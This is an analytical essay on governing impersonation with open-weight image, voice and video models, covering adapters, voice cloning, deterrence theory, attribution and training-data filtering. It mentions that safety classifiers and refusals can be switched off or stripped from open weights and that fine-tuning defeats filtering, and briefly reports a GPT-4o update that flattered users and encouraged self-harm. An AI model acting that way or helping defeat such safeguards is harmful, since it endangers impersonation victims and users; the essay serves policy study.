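# Governing impersonation with open-weight image, voice and video models when offenders cannot be deterred

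## How open-weight models are turned into imitations of real people

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. These models now produce photorealistic pictures, natural speech and short videos, and artists, film-makers, advertisers and researchers use them. Others use them to imitate real people, for example by making sexual images of a classmate, phoning an accounts department in the director's voice, or circulating a speech a politician never gave.

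The law usually responds to impersonation by finding the person responsible and making them pay or sending them to prison. The threat of punishment does little to deter many of these offenders, because the victim's courts cannot identify them, they live abroad, or a state shelters them. Governance therefore has to rely on intermediaries, the companies whose services offenders need. How much these companies can do depends on how people make the imitations and whose services they use.

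### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines a model's weights as the parameters that determine how it generates its outputs. They are a very large set of numbers arranged in tables, or matrices. Most image models work by diffusion. They start with random noise and remove it over a series of steps, guided by a written prompt, until a picture remains. The weights determine what the model removes at each step.

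The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's computers, and users send requests to it. OpenAI ran its image generator DALL-E 2 this way from April 2022. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI reported that it filtered sexual material out of the training data, blocked prompts with explicit content or celebrity names, checked the finished images and suspended suspicious accounts. Four months later, Stability AI published the weights of its image model, Stable Diffusion 1.0, with a licence, a user agreement and a classifier to block sexual images. But the classifier was a separate program on the user's own machine, and the user could switch it off. Kamachee and colleagues regard usage terms, such as those in the licence, as effectively unenforceable once the weights are open.

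The developer also cannot recall a model once its weights are public. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Taking down the official copy would make the model harder to find, but existing copies would still work.

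The developer also cannot see what people do with the copies. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) lists the indirect signs that remain, such as download counts, the base model that an uploader declares, and the sample images posted beside a file. Uploaders supply much of this information and can easily falsify it, and the signs disappear when a model moves to a private forum or messaging channel. Some developers ask for contact details and agreement to a use policy before a download. This gives them a record of who downloaded the weights but no control over how the weights are used.

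Some developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and these safeguards remain in the weights after download. They are easier to remove from an open-weight model than from a closed one, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to try. The concern is the minority who are determined to remove them. Since deployment controls are largely unavailable after release, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that open-weight models need a different margin of safety.

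Closed-weight models can be misused too. In late December 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing sexualised images of real women and girls. Kamachee and colleagues put the peak rate at 7,751 images an hour. On 9 January 2026 the social network X limited the chatbot's image function to paying subscribers, but Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website and mobile app. A company could still have switched the function off, which no company can do for a model already on thousands of private machines.

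### Fine-tuning and the adapter

A general image model that can draw a convincing woman may be poor at drawing one particular woman. Users can fix this by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on a small set of new pictures of her. This shifts the model's weights until its outputs resemble the pictures. Full fine-tuning takes substantial computing resources because it adjusts every weight, and it produces a file as large as the original model.

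Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a much cheaper way. They were working on language models at Microsoft, and the method later spread to image and video models. A layer of a model takes a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a matrix of weights W. Full fine-tuning replaces W with W plus a correction as big as W itself. Hu and colleagues supposed that the correction for any one task has a simple structure, so that a product of two thin matrices can stand in for it:

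W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Whoever trains the model chooses r, called the rank, and usually keeps it small. Training adjusts B and A but leaves W unchanged. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. Training on the new pictures then changes its behavior. Full fine-tuning of the layer adjusts d × k numbers, while training B and A adjusts only r × (d + k).

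In *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, Greenberg (2025) worked out the design of the open image model Flux from its published code and found that the model represents each small piece of text or image by 3,072 features. A matrix that maps 3,072 features to 3,072 features has 9,437,184 entries. At rank 16, B and A have 49,152 entries each, or 98,304 together, about 1% of the matrix they modify. At rank 4, the share is about 0.25%.

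The file that holds these thin matrices is called an adapter, or often a LoRA, after the method. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, storing a customised version of GPT-3 as an adapter reduced the file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions would take 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes, because they share one base model. Switching between them means subtracting one BA and adding another.

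A small adapter file can therefore store what a model needs to imitate a particular person. Users can post, trade and store these files separately from the base model, and one copy of the base model works with any number of them. An adapter is useless without the base model, but the base model may contain nothing about the victim, so its developer can truthfully say that it never trained a model to depict her.

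*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which found almost 35,000 likeness models on public hosts, reports that one can be made with just 20 images, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 15 minutes. The number of images comes from guidance on a model host and from uploaders' descriptions, and the memory and time come from an online tutorial. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images with the models, so they did not check how good a likeness this minimum produces. The descriptions of some of the most popular models cite around 200 images.

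Hawkins and colleagues describe the hardware as within the range of a consumer computer, but Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) say in *From Celebrities to Anyone* that 24 gigabytes is still beyond many users. This disagreement may not matter much for adapters, because once one person with a good graphics card has trained the file, everyone else can download it.

### Imitation from one photograph or a few seconds of speech

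An adapter stores a person's likeness in new weights, but several other methods leave the weights unchanged and take the likeness as an input each time the model is used. An image-editing model can regenerate one region of a photograph and keep the rest, including the real face. An image-to-video model animates a single still. Neither needs a collection of pictures of the target.

Cui and colleagues think that tools needing only one photograph have changed who is targeted. Over 41 days in early 2026, they collected posts from an anonymous image board where users request sexual images of real people and others make them. They identified 24,105 AI-generated items. People who were not celebrities were the targets in 55.8% of these, compared with 4.7% in earlier research, and in 60.3% of the videos. Their explanation is that twenty clear photographs are easy to find for an actress but hard to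 find for a colleague, while one is easy to find for nearly anybody. Consistent with this, the base model with the most adapters in circulation on the board produced 36.4% of the fully synthetic images of celebrities but only 18.2% of those of other people.

I would not read the jump from 4.7% to 55.8% as a measure of technical change alone.

The earlier research studied sites such as MrDeepfakes, then the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, which, unlike the image board, allowed only celebrity targets. The software used to distinguish celebrities from other people classified 88 of 100 test images correctly. Easy personalisation is also older than the comparison suggests. Kamachee and colleagues describe a method from September 2022 that needed three to five reference pictures. Still, the finding that ordinary people make up a large share of the targets is hard to dismiss, because the board's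 users themselves request the people they want to see.

Voice cloning requires even less. In January 2026 the Qwen Team released, under a permissive open licence, speech models that clone a voice from three seconds of recorded speech (*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, Qwen Team, 2026). The software condenses the recording into a list of numbers that describes the speaker, and the model then reads out any text in that voice. In the developers' tests, the smaller version, with 0.6 billion parameters, produced its first sound after 97 milliseconds, quick enough for conversation.

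A model that lacks this ability on release can acquire it later, so a list of what it can do on release day is a poor guide to what its descendants will do. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) adds one layer to a model that generates video with sound, then fine-tunes the model for a comparatively short time. The new layer starts at zero, like B in an adapter. In a test with 30 speakers, scored by three speaker-recognition networks, the resulting model's output resembled the reference voices more closely than the output of five dedicated cloning systems did.

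Face swaps replace the face in a video with another person's, and the newer methods approach live speed. In the experiments of *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025), a method that needs one picture took eleven to twelve minutes to convert ten minutes of high-definition video. The experimenters expected it to reach live speed at a lower resolution. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (2026) presents a streaming method intended for film production and live broadcasts. According to its ethics statement, efficient streaming may increase the risk of impersonation.

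A host can find and delete an adapter labelled with an actress's name, but it has no file about the victim to delete when the likeness comes from a photograph that the user supplies at home. In that case it hosts only a general tool, which thousands of other people use for harmless work.

### From developer to victim

Kamachee and colleagues trace the supply chain for sexual deepfake videos, most of which also applies to still images. A developer such as Alibaba or Stability AI trains a base model and publishes it on a model host, a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai where users download models. A modifier fine-tunes it for a narrower purpose and uploads the variant, which others may modify again. Some variants are built into a ready-made service, a website, app or bot that produces the imitation for a user who never handles a model. The fake then spreads through a distribution channel,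 such as a social network or messaging group, to an audience and sometimes to the victim. Casper and colleagues point out that these stages often take place in different jurisdictions, which makes it hard to determine who is accountable.

Not every offender uses the whole chain. Someone with technical skill can download a model once and do the rest at home, or rent processors from a compute provider if their own computer is too weak. Someone without skill can pay a ready-made service, for as little as six US cents an image, or ask a stranger to do it. On the image board that Cui and colleagues studied, the most active producer had posted 780 items. The middle of the chain is the least documented part. Ding and colleagues know of no study that connects "nudifier" services to the models they run on, so nobody can say with confidence how many of these services would fail if a given open-weight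 model were no longer available.

In a broader survey, Ding and colleagues drew on more than a hundred sources to sort the technologies behind non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) into eleven categories with five roles. NCII here means sexual or nude depictions of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent.

| Role | Categories | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; generative AI models; generative AI interfaces | The pictures behind a model, the model itself, and the app or site through which people use it |
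| Distribution | Distribution channels | Places where the images circulate |
| Proliferation and discovery | Deepfake creation communities; search engines; advertisement platforms; app stores | Ways for new users to learn the methods and find the tools |
| Infrastructural support | Developer platforms; critical service providers | Hosting for models and code; cloud, domain-name and sign-in services |
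| Monetisation | Payment processors | Payment to those who sell tools or images |

The map places model hosts under "developer platforms", ready-made services under "generative AI interfaces", and compute providers under "critical service providers". It is useful mainly because it shows how many companies an offender may depend on besides the one that made the model.

The map fits fraud badly because its makers built it for non-consensual intimate imagery. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) includes a 2019 case in a survey of voice-clone fraud. A caller using the cloned voice of a German chief executive pressed the finance chief of a British energy subsidiary to hurry a payment to a supplier. The firm lost US$243,000, which reached Mexico through a Hungarian shell company's account. A telephone carrier and the banks at either end of the transfers could have interrupted this, but the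 map has no category for either kind of company. Its payment processors handle the income of people who sell tools and images, whereas in fraud the victim sends the money, commonly by bank transfer. Its distribution channels hold material for an audience, but a phone call or video conference leaves nothing posted for a moderator to find. A map for fraud would therefore need a separate category for call carriers and conferencing services.

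### Who has to see or hear the fake

The three main harms differ in the audience they require, and that largely settles where an intermediary could still prevent them.

An image can be NCII even if only its maker ever sees it. Mai and colleagues explain that in England and Wales, creating an intimate image of an adult without consent is an offence separate from sharing it. US federal law covers only sharing. Viewers do not have to believe the image is real, because a picture that everyone knows is fake can still humiliate the person in it. However, NCII must depict a real, identifiable person. That person is usually easy to identify in a face swap or an edited photograph, which contains their own likeness, but there is no agreed measure of how closely a wholly synthetic image must resemble someone. If the subject is a child, the image is child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant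 and some legal definitions do not require a real child.

Taking an image down can limit its circulation but comes too late to prevent its creation. Many victims may never learn that there is an image to report. Cui and colleagues found that images of people who were not famous rarely left the thread in which they first appeared. To extort a victim, an offender only needs to show them the image or describe it.

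In fraud, the offender gains nothing by publishing the imitation, but needs one particular person to believe it for long enough to approve a payment or give up a password. Sometimes the target is an automated system instead. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) cites experiments in which synthetic speech got past the voice authentication of WeChat and Amazon's Alexa. The fake may exist only for the length of a call, and the best time to stop it is before any money is transferred.

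Political impersonation generally has to reach the public to work. A forged recording of a candidate achieves little unless voters hear it before the election. Platforms and broadcasters therefore have a chance to act, though a correction afterwards does little good. When the aim is to deceive a single official, as with a fake call from a foreign minister, the deception works like fraud and never appears on the platforms.

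Some cases belong under two headings. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 count by the American Sunlight Project, which found tens of thousands of AI-generated sexual images of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. The harm does not depend on voters mistaking the images for real photographs. Ding and colleagues also review research describing women who withdraw from online spaces for fear of such harassment, which for a politician is a political loss as well as a private one.

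## Judging whether the offender can be reached

Someone responding to a fake can pursue the person who made it or a company that person relied on. Pursuing the maker is usually fairer, and it leaves lawful users of the technology alone. But it protects future victims only if other would-be offenders think they could be pursued too.

### When a threat of punishment deters

The economic theory of crime, which goes back to a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker, treats an offender as someone who weighs a gain against a risk. Such a person offends if

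G > p × s

where G is the gain from the offence, p is the chance of a sanction and s is the size of the sanction, measured in the same units as the gain. The Global Antitrust Institute applies this condition to companies that break competition law, and counts private lawsuits as well as public enforcement towards p.

For impersonation, it helps to split p into the chance that someone identifies the offender, the chance that a court with power over the offender then hears the case, and the chance that the court imposes a sanction and can enforce it. The second and third are conditional on the previous step succeeding, so p is the product of all three.

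In an example with invented numbers, an offender expects to gain 500 and risks a sanction of 50,000. The three chances are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, so p is 0.02 and the expected cost is 1,000. That is twice the gain, so the offender is deterred. If the offender instead lives in a country that rarely cooperates, the middle chance falls to 0.01 and the expected cost drops to 20. Making the sanction ten times as large raises the expected cost only to 200, still less than the gain. The sanction would have to exceed 1.25 million to deter this person.

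Better policing would not deter the offender in this example either. Even if investigators identified every offender, and every case that reached court ended in the full penalty, the expected cost would be 0.01 × 50,000, or 500, which only equals the gain. When one of the three chances is close to zero, raising the other two adds little deterrence.

The condition is a simplification. The gain in sexual abuse is often revenge or gratification, which nobody can quantify, and a teenager may not weigh gains against penalties at all. Deterrence also depends on the offender's own estimate of p, which may be far from the truth. The formula treats a small chance of a huge penalty as equal to a large chance of a small one, but criminologists have generally found that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. If so, the formula overstates how much raising penalties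 deters. People can also know about a law without fearing it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) offers this interpretation of activity on three forums around the passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the 2025 US law against publishing intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent.

### Offenders who cannot pay

A court may find the offender and award damages that the offender cannot pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full what it legally owes. In the simplest form of his accident model, a person spends x on precautions, and an accident that does harm H then happens with probability q(x). The socially best level of spending minimises x + q(x)H. Someone whose assets A are smaller than H can lose only A, and so minimises x + q(x)A. That person takes too little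 precaution, because part of the harm falls on other people whatever the court decides.

The same reasoning applies to deliberate harm. In the first version of the example, with p at 0.02, the threat worked because the offender could pay 50,000. An offender who owns only 20,000 faces an expected cost of 400, which is less than the gain of 500. Raising the fine to a million does not change that expected cost.

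Legal writers have often used "judgment proof" for people who escape identification as well as for people who cannot pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating the two groups, and call a defendant who is never caught a "disappearing defendant". The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. If one offender in ten is caught, a court can in principle make up for the nine who escape by multiplying the penalty for the one, but not if that one has no money. Prison is the traditional answer to offenders without assets, but it requires an arrest or an extradition, so it does not work against a poor offender abroad who cannot be extradited.

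### Making a third party responsible

If neither fines nor prison reach the offender, the law can put a duty on someone the offender depends on. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when this is justified for parties who did not commit the misconduct and were not its main beneficiaries, but could have prevented it. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He arrives at four conditions:

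- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it.
- The third party lacks sufficient reason of its own to prevent it.
- The third party can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
- Legal rules can induce the third party to detect it at a reasonable cost.

The first condition is the deterrence question again, so the case for burdening an intermediary is weaker wherever the offender can be punished directly. The second condition varies by company. A social network that loses advertisers over abusive images already has a motive to remove them, while a business that earns its income from such images has a motive to keep them. The last two conditions contain several separate tests, which for impersonation can usefully be divided into five questions.

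1. Can the company see the abuse? A site that hosts an adapter with an actress's name on it can. A company that rents out processors may know little more than that a customer is using them.
2. Can it stop the abuse? A developer cannot, once its model's weights are public.
3. Can the law reach the company? An intermediary with no staff, assets or customers in the victim's country may be as far away as the offender.
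4. Can the offender replace it? Blocking one of two suppliers raises the offender's costs, while blocking one of two hundred may cost the offender an afternoon.
5. What lawful use is lost? The cost of detection includes more than the company's own expenses, because a rule that removes an abusive tool may also take it away from film-makers and researchers.

A company that passes the first three tests can still be a poor gatekeeper if it fails the fourth. The fifth needs particular attention when a law imposes heavy penalties, because a company that is penalized for every abuse it misses but not for blocking lawful uses has good reason to block too much.

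### Four kinds of offender

The three chances that make up p fail at different points for different people. A rough sorting looks like this:

| Offender | Identifying them | Bringing them to court | Making a sanction stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous individual | Main obstacle | Feasible if they live in a cooperating country | Prison possible, compensation often not |
| Offshore business | The brand is public, the owners often are not | Main obstacle | Difficult if the assets are abroad |
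| Organised fraud group | Difficult | Difficult | Difficult once the money has moved |
| State-linked campaign | Often possible, at least as a group | Close to impossible while the state protects them | Sanctions may reach some assets |

Whether an offender stays anonymous depends partly on how much effort goes into identifying them. The operator of MrDeepfakes stayed anonymous for years, until a joint investigation by Bellingcat, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and two Danish news organisations linked the site to a pharmacist in the Toronto area in May 2025. No police force will put that much effort into each of the thousands of images that circulate on a single anonymous board.

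Offshore businesses hide much less, because they need customers. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes providers of NCII that buy advertisements on mainstream social networks. A network of about 45,000 accounts on X, very likely automated or fake, had promoted one "nudifier" since April 2025. Such services are easy to find but can be hard to sue. In October 2025 a New Jersey teenager sued the company behind a nudifier that a schoolmate had allegedly used on photographs of her when she was 14. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believe its operators live in Belarus. TechCrunch reported in January 2026 that the lawyers were struggling even to serve the court papers.

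Fraud groups often combine the anonymity of the individual with the distance of the offshore firm.

In state-linked campaigns, the authorities may know who the offender is. According to the OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive, leads CopyCop, a Kremlin-backed network that publishes propaganda on more than 300 imitation news sites. The first of the three chances is then close to one, but the second is close to zero while Russia shelters him.

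The campaign known as Operation Overload, Matryoshka or Storm-1679 has run since at least September 2023. It makes short videos and pictures with the stolen logos of news organisations, posts them in bulk, and emails them to newsrooms and fact-checkers, apparently in part to waste their time. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, written with the research group Reset Tech, counted nearly 600 pieces of false content since September 2024. In these, the campaign misused the identities of more than 180 people and institutions, in some cases by faking the voices of journalists and public figures.

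The evidence about who directs the campaign is circumstantial. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer, 2026) reviews reports by Clemson University and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which link the campaign to Social Design Agency and Struktura, two Russian companies that run influence operations for the Russian presidential administration. The reports rely on similar tactics, shared distribution networks, and a Telegram channel that appears both in the campaign's network and in a leaked presentation from a connected organisation. The French government agency Viginum and the EU's diplomatic service only describe the campaign as pro-Russian. This evidence is enough for a government to warn voters, but probably not enough to convict any individual.

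Microsoft and Viginum both described the campaign publicly in June 2024, but exposure has not stopped it. In the two months to 28 August 2026, Meyer documented 141 videos about elections in Germany that very probably belong to it. The videos she analysed made false claims about 53 politicians, including accusations of murder and corruption. That September, *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) reported 16 videos that combined real footage of American actors with manipulated sound and CNN's logo, so that the actors appeared to tell people not to vote for Democrats.

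It is less clear how much harm the campaign does. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) found little sign that real people engaged with the posts in the second quarter of 2025, and attributed most of the apparent activity to bots. In the same quarter, 70% of the campaign's posts on X imitated media organisations and 7% imitated individuals, the latter down 30 percentage points. Copying a broadcaster's logo requires no generative model, although the videos often have an AI-generated voice-over. Even a perfect safeguard against imitating people's faces would therefore not have stopped most of this campaign.

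### Tracing a fake to the tool that made it

When the offender is out of reach, attention shifts to the model that may have been used. Its developer or host can fairly ask for evidence that the model was involved, but that evidence is often weaker than one would think from the headlines.

In July 2025, for example, WIRED reported that CheckFirst and Reset Tech had traced some pictures from the Operation Overload campaign to Flux, a family of image models from the German company Black Forest Labs. They had run the pictures through SightEngine, a commercial detection service, which gave a 99% likelihood that Flux had made them, and had produced similar-looking pictures by prompting Flux themselves. The pictures included invented scenes of Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris, so this evidence concerns fabricated events and does not show how the campaign imitated particular people.

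The identification is plausible but falls well short of proof. Producing a similar picture with Flux shows that Flux could have made the original, but other models may be able to do the same. The 99% is a classifier's score, and it does not mean the classifier is right 99 times out of 100 on pictures from an unknown source. Black Forest Labs publishes the weights of some Flux models and offers others only as an online service, and the published finding does not establish which kind the campaign used. This matters for governance because the company could close the offender's account only if the offender used the online service.

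*ImageAttributionBench* (Mou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested existing classifiers of this kind on pictures from 31 image generators, two of them open-weight Flux models. On clean pictures, the classifiers named the right generator 90.4% of the time on average. Shrinking, compressing or blurring the pictures, roughly as social networks do, reduced the average to 47.3%. That is still far better than the roughly 3% expected from guessing, and the best classifier still scored 90.0%. But the same classifier scored only 39.8%, even on clean pictures, when its training pictures all showed one kind of subject, such as cats or bedrooms, and the test pictures showed others. These classifiers seem to learn a good deal about what a picture shows, as well as the traces its generator leaves.

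Most attribution methods also have to choose from a fixed list of generators. *Face-trace* (2026) points out that such methods assume every picture comes from a generator in their training data. They therefore attribute a picture from a new model to a familiar one. This problem is likely to be worse for open-weight models, since anyone can fine-tune one into a variant that no list includes. *Face-trace* proposes rejecting pictures that fit no known generator and grouping them by resemblance, which could at least show that several fakes share an unknown source.

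Offenders' own mistakes can provide better evidence. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,646 French articles from CopyCop's 84 imitation news sites. About 9% of the articles, spread across 50 of the sites, contained text that the operators had forgotten to delete, such as the model's notes about its instructions. One article included a ten-point checklist, written by the model, confirming that the text condemned the French president and was favourable to Putin. Such leaks leave little doubt that a language model wrote the text, and they also reveal what the operator wanted, which no classifier can do.

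They do not necessarily reveal which model it was. To identify it, Icard and colleagues asked seven candidate models to rewrite the articles and measured how much each one changed. The method assumes that a model alters machine-written text less than human writing, because machine-written text already follows the patterns the model would produce. The results supported an earlier attribution to Meta's open-weight Llama 3 family, but they also pointed to models from the French company Mistral. Even with thousands of documents and a leaked set of instructions, the investigators could only narrow the tool down to families of models.

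Companies that run closed models have logs, which are better evidence than either method, but each company's logs cover only what was done on its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes operators who used ChatGPT to write the script for a video praising Russia's Africa Corps, and then to write prompts for a different video model. OpenAI could read the prompts but could not confirm which service had made the video. If an offender ran an open-weight video model at home, no company would have a log of the video being made.

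A classifier's score is enough to decide where to investigate, or to ask a developer to test its own model, but penalising a developer or restricting a model that thousands of other people use lawfully requires stronger evidence.

### Offenders who can be found

In many NCII cases the law can reach the offender, although the argument so far has assumed it cannot. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that the abuse often happens within schools and workplaces. Few strangers would want a sexual image of an accountant or a pupil, so the offender is often a classmate, a colleague or a former partner, and the victim may be able to name a suspect at once.

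The first conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act fits this description. *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, reports that James Strahler harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. He sent real and AI-generated nude images of them, distributed a fake sexual video of one woman to her co-workers, and threatened the women's mothers with more. He also put the faces of local boys into sexual videos. He called his victims and left voicemails. The case went from two local police agencies to the FBI, which had enough evidence for an arrest in June 2025. He pleaded guilty in April 2026, and 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he was sentenced to 15 years.

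All three chances were high here, and the sanction was severe. But although this was the first conviction under the Act, it is limited evidence about the Act itself. Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. Those offences explain most of his sentence, since the Act's maximum for publishing a fake of an adult is two years. The Act became law on 19 May 2025, about five months after he began harassing the women, so the threat of it could not have deterred most of what he did. It is not yet known whether his sentence deters other people.

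The case is more informative about intermediaries. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. If one of those companies had shut him out, he could have moved to another within minutes. The answer to the fourth of the five questions is therefore discouraging for an offender like this, and arresting him did what no single company could have done.

An offender beyond a regulator's reach can quickly come within it, as Australia's case against Anthony Rotondo shows. Rotondo had posted fake sexual images of prominent Australian women on MrDeepfakes. He was living in the Philippines when Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered him to remove them. He replied that the notice meant nothing to him because he was not an Australian resident. The regulator began proceedings in 2023, as soon as he returned to Australia, and in September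 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay A$343,500 plus costs.

The chance of bringing him to court was negligible while he stayed abroad, as he evidently knew, but it rose sharply once he came home. A regulator can therefore have good reason to open a file on someone it cannot yet reach, especially someone with family, property or citizenship in the victim's country. This does not help with a person who never intends to visit. As Shavell pointed out, the effect of a financial penalty also depends on whether the offender can pay. A civil penalty of this kind goes to the state, so it does not compensate the women in the images.

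An offender who can be found may still go unpunished. In the New Jersey case, according to the teenager's complaint, the local authorities declined to prosecute because evidence from the suspects' devices was hard to obtain. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) cites experts who warn that such cases are becoming harder to prosecute. If the offender is a child, courts may also be reluctant to impose a sentence severe enough to deter an adult. In such cases, the victim's own authorities lack the capacity or will to act, which a government can change without cooperation from abroad. Training police to seize and examine devices may help these victims more than imposing a new duty on a model developer.

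Some offences involve both an offender who can be reached and one who cannot. When a user of an anonymous image board asks a stranger to make a fake of a colleague, the stranger may be impossible to trace. But an investigation that starts with the victim's acquaintances has a chance of finding the user, who had access to a photograph and a reason to want the image.

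## Building safeguards in before a model is released

A developer cannot stop people from abusing a model once its weights are public, so it must build in any safeguards before release. How much it can do depends on the kind of impersonation. To make a sexual image of a real person, a model must be able to draw both naked bodies and that person. Developers can try to remove the ability to draw nudity, but they can do much less about likeness, because portrait artists and film-makers also want convincing faces, and an adapter can supply a particular face later.

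Developers can remove even less from a model to prevent fraud and political deception, because cloning a voice to request a bank transfer takes the same ability as cloning one to read an audiobook. Most research on developers' safeguards therefore concerns sexual content.

### Filtering the training data

Before training a model, a developer can run a classifier over the image dataset and discard any images it flags as sexual, in the hope that a model trained without such images will be bad at generating them.

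In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested how far removing unsafe pictures from the training data reduces a model's unsafe output. They trained the same image model on collections that differed only in size and in their share of unsafe pictures, which covered nine categories, from hate and violence to nudity. Each version produced 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe content. When 9.6% of about eight million training pictures were unsafe, a classifier judged 26.4% of the output unsafe. At 1.2%, the level in the original collection, it judged 20.6% unsafe. With every flagged picture removed from the training data, 16.6% of the output was still judged unsafe.

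Pictures the classifier missed explain only part of the remaining unsafe output. When Friedrich and colleagues removed every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of the output was still unsafe. The model could apparently combine harmless things it had learned into an unsafe picture. The share of unsafe pictures in the training data also mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output in a collection of 7.9 million and 26.2% in a collection of one million.

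This kind of filtering seems to do little harm to lawful users. The filtered models scored no measurably worse on three standard tests of image quality and fit to the prompt. About 1% of the images produced from harmless prompts were unsafe, whatever the training data. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), which trained a faster version of a Flux model, set a strict limit on sexual content and still kept over 90% of the public image dataset it used.

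Filtering out something more ordinary than nudity has worse side effects. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) examined a proposal from child-safety organisations to remove pictures of children from collections that also contain adult sexual content, so that a model cannot combine the two. The best detector found about 94% of the pictures of children, so it would miss millions in a collection of billions. In one test set, it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. One of the two models trained on filtered data became worse at drawing playgrounds.

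Testing such a filter on real abuse material would be illegal and unethical, so Creţu and colleagues used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They measured how hard it is to get the forbidden picture by the time it takes:

t₁ + t₂ × Q

Here t₁ is the time needed to alter the model, t₂ is the time needed to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, Q is the smallest n for which 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95. For someone who uses the model without altering it, t₁ is zero, and filtering can only raise Q. In the experiments Q was at most 12, and a graphics card makes a picture in seconds. After brief fine-tuning, the filtered model's Q was the same as an unfiltered model's on one dataset and one attempt higher on the other.

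Filtering also made no significant difference to personalisation, the capability that matters most for impersonation. Five raters were as confident that they recognised a particular person in the filtered models' pictures as in the unfiltered models'. The panel was small, but the result is to be expected because an adapter supplies the person's likeness.

Fine-tuning would defeat even a perfect filter. Creţu and colleagues tested this with a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, so the model could not have seen it. After fine-tuning, the model drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. They conclude that filtering images of children out of the training data offers "no protection to open-weight models". This is fair for offenders willing to fine-tune the model or download a version that someone else has fine-tuned, but less clearly right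 for people who use the official model unaltered.

The protection can also weaken without anyone intending it. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their fully filtered model on a small set of entirely safe pictures, its share of unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points, more than the roughly four points by which filtering had lowered it.

### What happened when Stable Diffusion was filtered

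The best evidence of how users respond to a filtered model, which laboratory tests cannot show, comes from Stable Diffusion. This is because Stability AI trained the first version on largely unfiltered web pictures, filtered out adult content for the second, and then appears to have reversed that change. Kamachee and colleagues counted the models on Civitai that were derived from each generation and tagged as sexual content.

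| Generation | First released | Adult content filtered out | Sexual-content models | Ratio of sexual to other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | August 2022 | No | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | November 2022 | Yes | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Apparently not | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Searches for sexual images showed a similar pattern, with at least 179,345 results for 1.x, more than 300,000 for SDXL and 128 for 2.x. The fall from 37,075 models to 186 makes filtering look very successful.

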